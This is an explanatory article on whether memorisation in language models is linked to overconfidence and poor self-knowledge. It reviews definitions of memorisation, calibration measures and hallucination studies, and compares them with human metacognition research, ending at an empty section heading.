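# Memorisation and missing self-knowledge in language models: whether the two failures are linked

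## What memorisation, self-knowledge and calibration mean

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. It can answer a question by recall, when the answer is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or by derivation, when it works the answer out from the information in the question and general rules. Models that do well on familiar problems often get slightly changed versions wrong. Models also tend to overstate how likely they are to be right. Researchers disagree about whether the first failure helps to cause the second, partly because they use terms differently. "Memorisation" alone has at least three definitions in the literature.

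In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides in on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. If the riddle says he leaves on Monday instead, there is no trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model might still answer both versions with the horse and report 95% confidence each time. Its second answer would repeat a solution that no longer fits, and its confidence would give the reader no hint that anything had changed.

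*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on thirty pairs of this kind. The models solved 84.9% of the genuine riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while a hundred human adults solved 50.5% and 80.5% respectively. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from reading a trick into a plain question. None of the models used an extended reasoning mode, in which a model writes long working before it answers. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the literal reading most of the time, so how far accuracy falls on altered riddles depends on the model.

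Fascendini and colleagues did not ask for confidence, so their experiment covers only the first half of the imagined case. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found a similar fall on 149 altered versions of 25 classic puzzles. They wrote that models "confidently reproduce" the old solutions, but "confidently" describes the tone, since they scored only answers and reasoning steps. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, comes closer to the second half. Adding an irrelevant passage to sixty graduate economics problems cut the accuracy of 38 models by 12.3 percentage points, yet on average the models rated the problems as easier with the passage than without it. Those problems had appeared in no public source, so a model can misjudge its chances even on a problem it has not memorised.

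### Three definitions of memorisation

The narrowest definition of memorisation requires an exact copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contain a passage of *k* tokens followed directly by *s*, and the model produces *s* when it is given that passage as a prompt and always chooses the likeliest next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. For example, if the training data include the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model produces the number when given the first four words, then the number is extractable with four words of context.

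Fascendini and colleagues ran a version of this test on their riddles. Given the first 40% of a riddle's text, models completed up to 43% of the riddles nearly word for word. Stronger memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving the original (odds ratio 1.43) and lower odds of solving its altered version (odds ratio 0.76). The test misses cases where a model has stored the solution to a riddle but expresses it in words that appear nowhere in its training data.

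Other definitions compare models that trained with an item and models that trained without it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, says that a learning algorithm memorises the label of an example if the resulting model predicts that label, while a model that trained on the same data minus this one example probably would not. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned the idea into a measure for text, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates in essentially this form:

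mem(x) = average of L(A(S), x) over subsets S that contain x − average of L(A(S′), x) over subsets S′ that do not

Here A is the training procedure, S and S′ are random subsets of the training data, and L(f, x) is the accuracy of model f on item x. General knowledge cancels out in the difference. A model that never read one page about Paris will still name the capital of France, because many other pages mention it. The method requires a great deal of training. According to the survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhang and colleagues used 400 models, and the items with high scores were mostly unusual passages, such as text in capitals, tables and multilingual text. Carlini and colleagues considered the approach impractical for large models.

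Feldman argues that learning systems may have to store single examples to come near the best possible accuracy, because real data have a long tail of rare cases and a system sees too few of each to extract a rule. On this account, memorisation is not a fault in itself. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that a model may be able to handle new cases by combining rare items it has stored.

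The same text can count as memorised under one definition but not the other. The cowboy riddle appears on many web pages, so a model trained without one of those pages will recite the riddle just as well. The leave-out measure for that page is therefore close to zero, even though the riddle easily passes the extraction test.

Outsiders usually cannot apply either definition to a commercial model, because they do not know what it was trained on. *LogitTrace* (2025) therefore infers memorisation from a model's behaviour. The paper studies how to detect contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in training data. The third definition is also based on behaviour. Under it, the signs of memorisation are high accuracy on original problems and lower accuracy on altered versions, which change the wording, numbers or facts but require the same skill.

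Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, gave this definition a number. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out from the characters' statements who is which. A program generated the puzzles, altered them and computed the new solutions. Some alterations changed the logic by replacing a statement or part of one. Others changed the language, for example through unusual names, a new order of statements or swapped roles. The memorisation score is

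score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio) = (puzzles solved − puzzles solved consistently) / all puzzles

where the consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after alteration. If a model solves 90 puzzles out of 100, and 40 of the 90 survive alteration, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 40/90) = 0.5.

Xie and colleagues then trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles, with 1,000 examples for most puzzle sizes. On training puzzles with eight characters the score reached about 0.5, which means the model solved roughly half of the puzzles but failed on them after a small change. When the roles were reversed so that knights lied, accuracy fell almost to zero, and the score for Llama3-8B was about 0.8.

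That last figure probably overstates how much the models memorised the puzzles. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models associate knights with honesty. That association would come from ordinary text rather than from the thousand training examples. A drop in accuracy on altered problems is good evidence of memorisation only if the alteration adds no new trap and keeps the difficulty the same. The choice of problems also matters. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses "unpuzzles", famous puzzles with a small edit that makes them trivial. Its instructions for contributors were to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer and to try again if they did not. Puzzles collected this way prove that the error exists but exaggerate how common it is. A low memorisation score does not prove reasoning either, since a model that solves nothing also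 scores zero.

Under the third definition, a model has memorised particular training items when it has stored them and so does well on them but markedly worse on equally hard variants. This definition is still the most useful for questions about self-knowledge, because it separates having stored an item from being able to do the task. *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) bases its MIRAGE score on the same comparison.

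### Why recall and derivation mix

A model that memorises answers may also be learning to derive them. Xie and colleagues' models got better at new puzzles while memorising more of the training puzzles. After training on 10,000 eight-character puzzles with answers but no working, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen puzzles of that size, up from almost none.

Single answers also mix recall and derivation. Someone who solves a school arithmetic problem recalls that seven eights are fifty-six and derives what to multiply. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested models on a problem they can get wrong by recalling what they should derive. It alters the Monty Hall problem, where a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better to switch. In the new version, two doors hide sheep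 and one hides a car. The contestant wants one particular sheep, and the host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door and reveals the other sheep. If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host had to reveal the other one. If it hides the car, the host would have revealed the other one only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely as the remaining door to hide the wanted sheep, and the contestant should stay. Several models answered "switch". A correct solution also requires recalling the rules of conditional probability, but these models apparently recalled the conclusion along with the set-up.

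In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) treat recall and reasoning as the two ends of a scale. They had GPT-4o rate exam questions by how much reasoning each needs, and compared the ratings with where each question fell along one direction in a model's internal activity. The rank correlations were 0.84 and 0.75 in two models, and programming tasks, which call on both abilities, landed near the middle. However, the ratings describe the question, so a reasoning question whose solution a model has memorised would still count as a reasoning question.

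Readers cannot tell from a model's output, even when it includes written working, whether the model derived an answer or memorised it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut short the chain of thought, the reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer, and made the model answer immediately. On school-level mathematics in English and other well-covered languages, the model got about one problem in five right before it had written any steps. These early correct answers largely disappeared on competition problems. Liu and colleagues interpret most of them as worked out without written steps, but also find partial memorisation.

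### Reading a model's confidence

Self-knowledge is a model's ability to judge which questions it can answer correctly. Many papers call it metacognition, psychology's term for monitoring one's own thinking. Researchers study it through confidence, the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes several ways to obtain that probability, which involve asking the model for it, reading it from the model's output probabilities, or repeating the question and checking how often the answers agree.

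The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. A prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the scale. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asks before the attempt, showing the model a programming problem and telling it to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. The wording of the question matters because, as *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) notes, rating the difficulty of a problem differs from rating the certainty of an answer. The ratings that Akimitsu collected are of difficulty.

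The second method uses the probabilities that the model computes for each token as it writes. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, takes the average of their logarithms over an answer of L tokens:

signal = (1/L) × Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

This score is not yet a probability that the answer is right. Cacioli describes it as a measure of fluency, which matters when the model has memorised the answer word for word. In a variant, the model is shown its finished answer and asked whether it is true, and the score is the probability it assigns to "true" against "false".

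The third method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 14 out of 20 replies name the same city, confidence in that city is 0.7. Agreement can mislead, because a model may repeat a stored wrong answer every time. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy but left agreement across five repetitions essentially unchanged. However, the experiment used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's replies.

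A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence may not match, and Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. The models often changed their answers under pressure from the assertions of supposed peers, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1.

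A hallucination is a plausible but false answer that a model gives as if it were true. The alternative is abstention, or declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Abstention helps only if the model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, and that depends on how well its confidence predicts whether its answers are correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers that a model gives at 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

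ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are that group's accuracy and average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC, which *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1.0 means perfect separation.

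Cacioli uses two invented models to show that ECE and AUROC can rank models in opposite orders. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its ECE is 0.16 and its AUROC is 1.0. Model A has the better ECE, but Model B is more useful for deciding which answers to check.

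Real models fall in between. On trivia questions, Cacioli measured AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.85 in four small models. The least accurate of the four, a base model (one trained only to predict text and not yet to follow instructions), had the highest AUROC, and the most accurate had the lowest. Four models are too few to support a rule, and on a second set of questions accuracy did not predict how informative a model's confidence was. Still, knowing more answers is evidently different from knowing which answers one knows. A model whose confidence separates the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong can also fail to separate right from wrong answers to a single question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that when a model had got a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

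### Ten answers at 90% confidence

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with 90% confidence. It has memorised five of the questions and gets all five right. The other five are altered problems, and it gets two right.

| Questions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Altered | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | 0.90 | +0.50 |
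| All ten | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |

The model is slightly underconfident on the memorised questions and badly overconfident on the altered ones. But all ten answers share one level of confidence, so the ECE calculation puts them in a single group and gives 0.20, which suggests moderate overconfidence throughout. An average can therefore hide a link between memorisation and overconfidence.

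The mix of questions can hide poor calibration almost entirely. If eight questions were memorised and two were altered, and accuracy on each kind stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 88% and the gap only 0.02. A contaminated test could therefore make a model look well calibrated even though its confidence is unreliable on new questions.

Splitting the average shows a pattern but does not explain it. On the altered problems, the model's accuracy fell while its confidence stayed the same. Memorisation could explain this, but a model that reported 90% confidence on every problem, regardless of what it had memorised, would produce the same table. Adding equally hard problems that resemble nothing in the training data would distinguish the two explanations. If confidence is also 90% on those problems, memorisation is not what keeps it high.

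*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related check on LifeEval, a set of 751 questions that a model can sometimes answer from memorised actuarial tables. Overconfidence remained in the 4,188 responses where a judge model found no evidence of such memorisation. The judge may have missed recall that left no trace in the text, but the result makes it hard to attribute all of the overconfidence on those questions to memorised tables.

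## How research on memorisation, calibration and hallucination grew apart

Few studies, LifeEval among them, record both a model's confidence and signs that it had memorised the answer. Research on memorisation, calibration and hallucination began with separate practical problems, and researchers in each field chose measurements that suited their own problem.

Suppose someone asks a model who invented the light bulb, and it names Thomas Edison with 95% confidence. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives this answer as an example of a popular error that models pick up from their training text. Edison developed and sold the light bulb but was not its original inventor. A memorisation researcher would search the training data for the model's sentence and record a match if it was there. A hallucination researcher would compare the sentence with the historical record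 and mark it false. A calibration researcher would also mark it wrong, and note that 95% was far too high. One would need all of these observations about the same answer to learn whether the model was overconfident because it had stored the sentence.

### Memorisation research and the risk of leaks

Memorisation research grew largely out of a concern for privacy. If a model's training data include someone's phone number, a stranger might be able to extract it. In 2021, Carlini and others tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave it the opening words of passages from its training data and recovered hundreds of memorised examples (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*). Copyright became a second concern. Some open models can recite the first pages of the Harry Potter books, and The New York Times has sued OpenAI, claiming that it trained on the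 newspaper's articles without a licence and that ChatGPT could reproduce substantial passages of them.

A third concern is contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and make test scores meaningless. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) places both memorisation and contamination under data preparation, the first of six stages in a model's life. It says that contamination forces researchers to distinguish reasoning from "mere recall" of test questions, but also that people often view memorisation as a privacy risk.

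The extraction test suits the original concern about privacy. Xiong and colleagues report that larger models memorise more, and that models trained on text containing duplicates produced ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on deduplicated text. Neither finding requires checking the output against correct answers. Leaking a medical record is a privacy problem even if the record is inaccurate, so researchers had little reason to ask whether the output was true or how sure the model was of it.

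This research does use probabilities, but for another purpose. In membership inference, researchers test whether a text was in the training data, and they commonly treat an unusually high probability for the text as a sign that the model was trained on it. Calibration researchers treat the same token probabilities as a sign that an answer is right. The two readings conflict when a model has memorised a false statement, such as the sentence about Edison.

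Even the word "calibrated" has a different meaning in memorisation research. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) reports a "calibrated" rate of memorisation, which uses control passages from outside the training data to account for text that a model could produce without having seen it. This calibration does not measure whether the model's confidence is accurate.

Xiong and colleagues organise their survey around definitions, causes, detection, mitigation and legal risk. In a short passage on other undesirable behaviour, they ask whether reducing memorisation would also reduce hallucination, and write that they have seen no study of this.

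### Calibration research and the question of trust

Research on calibration is older than modern machine learning (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). In 2022, Kadavath and others published an influential paper on calibration in language models, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which measured, among other things, the probability that a model assigns to its own answer being true. Such methods are meant for practical use. If a model's confidence is informative, for example, a hospital can send the diagnoses the model is unsure of to a specialist and save time on the rest.

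Researchers in this field need questions with known answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues list the usual test sets, including TriviaQA for general knowledge, GSM8K for school mathematics and MMLU for exam questions in many subjects. They classify these sets by type of task but not by whether the questions were in a model's training data, although the sets have been public for years and a model may well have been trained on them.

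Their account of the sources of uncertainty has a similar gap. They name four: an ambiguous question, unreliable reasoning steps, missing or wrong knowledge in the model's parameters, and variation between repeated answers. Missing knowledge covers facts absent from the training data. They omit the opposite case, in which the training data included the exact question and its answer, so the model may look better calibrated than it is.

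Researchers who use the term "metacognition" have borrowed more refined measures from psychology. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe one called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Here d′ measures how well a model performs the task, and meta-d′ measures, on a comparable scale, how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. An M-ratio of 1 means that the confidence reflects all the information used to answer, and a lower ratio means that some of it is lost. The M-ratio therefore corrects for differences in accuracy between models but not for the reasons they are accurate, so a model that recalls half of the answers from memory and a model that derives them all could receive the same score.

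Liu, Gani and colleagues review how self-knowledge varies with model size, post-training, the randomness of a model's replies and the method of estimating confidence. They call research on the subject "sparse and fragmented". Their table of contents has a heading for "metamemory" but none for memorised training data. The metamemory section covers experiments in which GPT models largely failed to predict their own future memory performance, which is a different task from judging what training has already stored.

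### Hallucination research and the comparison with facts

Older language models often wrote nonsense that anyone could spot. Alansari and Luqman explain that newer models write so fluently that their false statements are hard to detect, and that in law these models may invent court cases. Hallucination researchers therefore check a model's output against an outside source, such as Wikipedia or a document it was asked to summarise.

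The standard categories follow from this method. A "factuality" hallucination conflicts with the world, as when a model names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. A "faithfulness" hallucination conflicts with the user's instructions, with the text supplied or with logic. In Alansari and Luqman's example of a logical conflict, a model calculates 5 + 5 × 5 and gives 50. These categories describe what an answer conflicts with, not how the model produced it. A model might give 50 because it added before multiplying, which is failed derivation, or because it had stored the wrong answer from a web page where many people made that mistake.

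Surveys of hallucination mention memorisation, usually as one cause among many. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, list "overfitting and memorization" among ten causes. Their main evidence is that GPT-2 can reproduce long training passages word for word, which shows that it copies but does not by itself show that it gives false answers. Their search method may have limited what they could say about memorisation. They began with 157 candidate articles and kept 30. Their example search terms cover hallucination, factual inconsistency and reliability, but not memorisation or calibration. They also excluded papers that mentioned hallucination only in passing, which could easily include studies of memorisation.

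Alansari and Luqman attribute hallucination both to text that appears too often in the training data and to facts that appear too rarely. Both explanations could be true, but testing either requires an estimate of how often the data contain each fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) moves in this direction by relating the recall of facts to model size and topic frequency, and it also cites the memorisation literature.

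Calibration and hallucination research are closer to each other than either is to memorisation research. Many methods for detecting hallucinations flag answers with low confidence, although Alansari and Luqman warn that these methods often miss confident errors. The two fields also share test sets. TruthfulQA, which is built on common misconceptions, appears in surveys of both. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) cites it along with a hallucination survey and the work of Kadavath and others.

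### Practical reasons for the split

Most developers keep their training data secret, and many models with downloadable weights come without it. Xiong and colleagues note that researchers can confirm what a model trained on only if the model is open. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* therefore uses OLMo 2, whose public training corpus shows which Wikipedia passages the model had seen. Secrecy considerably narrows the choice of models, but it does not fully explain the split, because calibration researchers could use OLMo 2 as well.

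Confidence is also hard to measure in closed models. In the overview of methods by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 22 of 35 entries require access to a model's internal workings or output probabilities. Researchers can ask a closed model to state its confidence, but the answers are coarse. Liu, Gani and colleagues describe an experiment in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. Ratings this coarse could hide a modest difference in confidence between memorised and new questions.

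The greatest obstacle to combining the fields may be their test materials. Memorisation researchers mostly use passages of text, which have a known source but no right answer. Calibration and hallucination researchers use questions that have a right answer but usually no record of whether the model trained on them. Adding another measurement to existing results is therefore not enough. Researchers could instead train models on chosen material, as Xie and colleagues did with logic puzzles, and also ask those models for their confidence.

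### Memorised translations that broke under small changes

A few studies combined two of the fields despite these obstacles. Machine translation researchers had used "hallucination" since at least 2018 for output that has little to do with the source sentence. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) asked whether models are most likely to hallucinate on sentences they have memorised.

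They trained ten small models to translate German into English, each on a random 101,000 of about 160,000 sentence pairs. They used the leave-out definition to measure how far the models had memorised a pair, and scored each translation by its overlap with the reference translation.

Raunak and colleagues then compared the 100 most memorised sentences with 100 random others. They added one word to the front of each German sentence, trying 30 common words in turn. They counted a hallucination if the model had translated the original sentence acceptably but gave an almost entirely different translation after the word was added. The results depended on how they had measured overlap when picking the memorised sentences.

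| Measure of overlap | Hallucinations among 100 memorised sentences | Hallucinations among 100 random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs of characters | 51 | 1 |
| Runs of words | 42 | 2 |
| Exact match of the whole translation | 8 | 4 |

The first two rows show a very large difference. The difference in the third could easily be due to chance, though exact matching is a crude way to rank sentences because it gives no credit for translations that nearly match the reference.

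A more serious difficulty is that the memorised sentences were often strange. One was "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", translated as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". Odd sentences might confuse a translation model for reasons unrelated to memorisation, and Raunak and colleagues left that question to later work. One check would be to see whether adding the same word also ruins the translations of models that had never trained on the sentence, but those models might not translate the original sentence acceptably.

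Their second experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. They added 21,000 false sentence pairs to the training data. In one version, 21 English sentences each appeared 1,000 times as the supposed translation of unrelated German sentences. They then tested the model on 21 unseen German sentences. It hallucinated on nine, and eight of those nine translations were exact copies of training sentences. A model trained without the false pairs hallucinated on none. The effect was weaker from English into German, with two hallucinations out of 21, both copies. The model's score on an ordinary test barely fell, from 33.65 to 33.26, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

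These experiments support a link between memorisation and hallucination, at least in small translation models. They do not directly test self-knowledge, because Raunak and colleagues did not record confidence. A model could have assigned low probability to the copied sentences, and a calibration researcher would then have found nothing wrong with its confidence.

### Statements that models already held to be true

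In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether much larger models could tell if a statement follows from a short text. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas". McKenna and colleagues replaced the text with a random one about the same people or places, such as "George Bush resided in Texas". The statement is still true but no longer follows, so a model that answers "yes" has made an error.

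They also asked each model separately whether the statement was true, false or unknown. All three models were about twice as likely to answer wrongly that a statement followed from the text if they had labelled it true. A model that relied only on the text would not show this difference.

McKenna and colleagues then returned to the original texts and split the questions into two groups, based on whether a model that simply affirmed whatever it classified as true would answer them correctly. The scores below run from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect performance.

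| Model | Increase in false "yes" answers for statements the model held true | Score when memory favours the right answer | Score when memory favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 79.1 | 31.5 |

Names appeared to connect a question to the stored material. Swapping them for other real names left the right answers unchanged, but the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 66.5% with rare names and to 55.3% with common ones. Telling the models to ignore memorised material made little difference. LLaMA and PaLM had received no post-training, so the behaviour must come from the initial training on text.

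Besides relying on stored statements, the models tended to say "yes" when the text used a rarer expression than the statement did. This shortcut often works, because specific words are rarer than general ones and "she sprinted" implies "she ran". When the names were hidden, so that the models could hardly recall stored statements, a rarer expression in the text still made false "yes" answers 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely. A model can therefore hallucinate by applying a general pattern where it doesn't hold, without recalling any particular statement.

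Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about memorisation. In a manual check, McKenna and colleagues found that 9.6% of the random texts happened to support the statement, so some answers counted as errors were correct. More importantly, they did not check the training data, which were secret for some models. They inferred that a model had seen a statement if the model labelled it true. But a model can label "Google owns YouTube" true from general knowledge, without having memorised any particular page. The experiment is therefore good evidence that recall interferes with derivation, but weaker evidence about the memorisation of particular items.

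McKenna and colleagues did use a form of confidence, the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer, to calculate the scores in the table. But they used these probabilities to rank the statements by how likely each was to follow from its text, and did not compare them with the models' accuracy. The results therefore do not show whether the models were more confident in errors caused by memory than in their other errors.

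Later surveys did not fully take this work into account. Alansari and Luqman write that hallucination is less frequent in inference tasks because the model chooses from a few fixed options and has less room to invent. That is reasonable if hallucination means made-up content, but McKenna and colleagues counted any false "yes" as a hallucination, and by that definition inference tasks produce many.

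A more recent study, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), finds that hallucination can come before memorisation. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for answers it has generated, models memorised false statements from their own output. The effect hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the answer options in their test or switched to another training algorithm. It generally did not appear for hallucinations that had come with a wrong final answer. If the training rewarded only the final answer, that would explain the difference, because false statements made before a right answer would have been rewarded along with it.

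### Whether the link was new in 2025

Kale and Nadadur wrote in 2025 that existing studies treated memorisation and poor self-knowledge as separate issues. They said that, to their knowledge, the connection between memorisation and overconfident self-knowledge "has not been explored before".

The earlier experiments contradict only a broader version of this claim. Raunak and colleagues had linked memorisation to hallucination four years before, and McKenna and colleagues had linked recalled statements to false inferences two years before. Neither group asked a model to judge which questions it could answer or tested whether its confidence matched its accuracy. Hallucination and overconfidence often occur together, but a model can give a false answer with low confidence, so evidence of one is not enough to establish the other.

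The claim is harder to reconcile with Kale and Nadadur's own introduction, where they write that researchers have "only rarely" named problems such as memorisation as causes of overconfident self-knowledge, and cite a 2024 paper by Slonski on memorisation. If Slonski did name memorisation as a cause, Kale and Nadadur were not the first to propose the link. It is safer to say that they designed an early experiment aimed directly at the link, in which models judged whether they could solve altered versions of their own problems. Kale and Nadadur had no access to the training data of the closed models they tested, and inferred memorisation from how the models' judgements changed.

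## The case that the two failures have one cause

Kale and Nadadur argue that memorisation leads a model to overrate its abilities. A model that has stored the solutions to many physics problems gets those problems right, and may therefore judge that it is good at physics. If so, poor self-knowledge is partly a side effect of memorisation, and reducing memorisation should also improve the model's self-knowledge.

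Their argument depends on four claims:

1. Training stores the answers to some problems, which makes those problems easy for the model.
2. The model has no reliable mark of whether it recalled an answer or derived it.
3. The model treats the ease of a problem as a sign that it has the skill the problem calls for.
4. The model extends that judgement to similar problems that it cannot solve.

All four are empirical, since none follows from the definition of memorisation or the design of language models. There is good evidence that stored answers make problems easy. For example, Xie and colleagues' models solved puzzles from their training data and then failed on slightly changed versions. It is less certain that models lack any mark of where an answer came from, because their internal activity might differ between recall and derivation even when the written answers look alike.

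Ease is a human experience. The probability a model gives to each token of its answer is probably the nearest measurable counterpart, and it is high throughout a memorised passage. For models, the claim about ease would then be that stated confidence rises with this probability, whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out soundly.

The argument depends most on the last claim. High confidence in a memorised answer is usually justified, and the model goes wrong only if it is just as confident about a problem whose solution it has not stored. To test the argument, researchers must therefore record a model's stated confidence on altered problems and check whether it then solves them.

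Kale and Nadadur compare the model to a medical student who has memorised past cases, feels confident, and misdiagnoses a slightly different patient. In a later version of the paper, published alone in 2026, Kale writes that a student who has treated one patient successfully does not assume that they can treat every equally difficult case, whereas language models behave as if one success meant they could handle every equally difficult problem. The two versions disagree about whether people make this mistake. Psychologists have found that people do make several similar mistakes.

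### Parallels in human memory

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge where a memory came from. On this account, people infer a memory's origin from features such as how much sensory detail it contains, rather than from a label stored with it, and they sometimes get it wrong. An encyclopedia article with the same title gives the example of someone who has to decide whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it.

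Johnson and colleagues discuss cryptomnesia, an error in which a person recalls an idea but believes they have just thought of it. According to the argument, models also mistake recall for derivation. But this mistake need not affect the person's opinion of their own abilities, so the parallel supports only the claim about missing marks.

Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, studied how seeing an answer distorts people's judgement. They describe an earlier experiment by Kelley and Jacoby, who asked people how hard others would find an anagram. People who had first solved the anagram themselves predicted its difficulty quite well, but people who saw the solution beside it were much less accurate. In another experiment, people tapped the rhythm of a familiar song and expected listeners to recognise it about half the time, but the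 listeners recognised fewer than 3% of the songs.

In Koriat and Bjork's first experiment, 24 students studied 60 pairs of words for four seconds each. A third of the pairs were unrelated, a third weakly associated and a third strongly associated, such as "lamp" and "light". After each pair, the students estimated their chance of recalling the second word when they saw only the first. They overestimated their recall of unrelated pairs and underestimated their recall of strongly associated ones. These errors partly offset each other, so the average prediction (61%) was close to the average recall (58%). Koriat and Bjork had expected overestimates for the weakly associated pairs too, but found no reliable difference between predicted and actual recall. In older data that they reanalysed, students predicted that they would recall 29% of unrelated pairs and recalled 19%.

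Koriat and Bjork argue that two words shown together seem connected, and the reader does not think of the other words that the first might have brought to mind. In *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, they later reduced the illusion by giving people experience of the test or by delaying their judgements.

These experiments support the claim that people mistake ease for ability, but they differ from the case of a language model in two ways. The students could see the answer when they made their judgement but not when they took the test, while a model that has stored an answer still has it at the test. The students also judged the same pairs they were later tested on, so the experiments do not show that people extend a judgement to similar problems.

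*What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (Reder and Ritter, 1992) offers a closer parallel. Reder and Ritter trained participants on unfamiliar multiplications such as 23 × 27. Before answering each problem, participants had to say very quickly whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to compute it. At first, they seemed to sense whether they knew the answer. Reder and Ritter then separately varied how often participants had seen a complete problem and how often they had seen its parts. The feeling of knowing followed the frequency of the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. A person who had often seen 23 and 27 in other problems might therefore feel that they remembered the product without having learned it.

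The effect also occurs with trivia questions. *Why Students Think They Understand*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, describes an experiment in which Reder made certain words familiar to participants and then asked them trivia questions containing those words, such as one about the golf term for a score of one under par. Participants tended to say they knew the answers whether or not they did.

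If language models behave in the same way, a model could be overconfident about a problem because the wording is familiar, even if it has stored no answer. Its poor self-knowledge would still come from its training data, but not from memorising particular items. Overconfidence should be greatest on altered versions of memorised problems if stored answers cause it. If familiar wording causes it instead, it should appear on any problem phrased in common terms and shrink when rarer terms replace them.

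### The experiment in *Mirage of Mastery*

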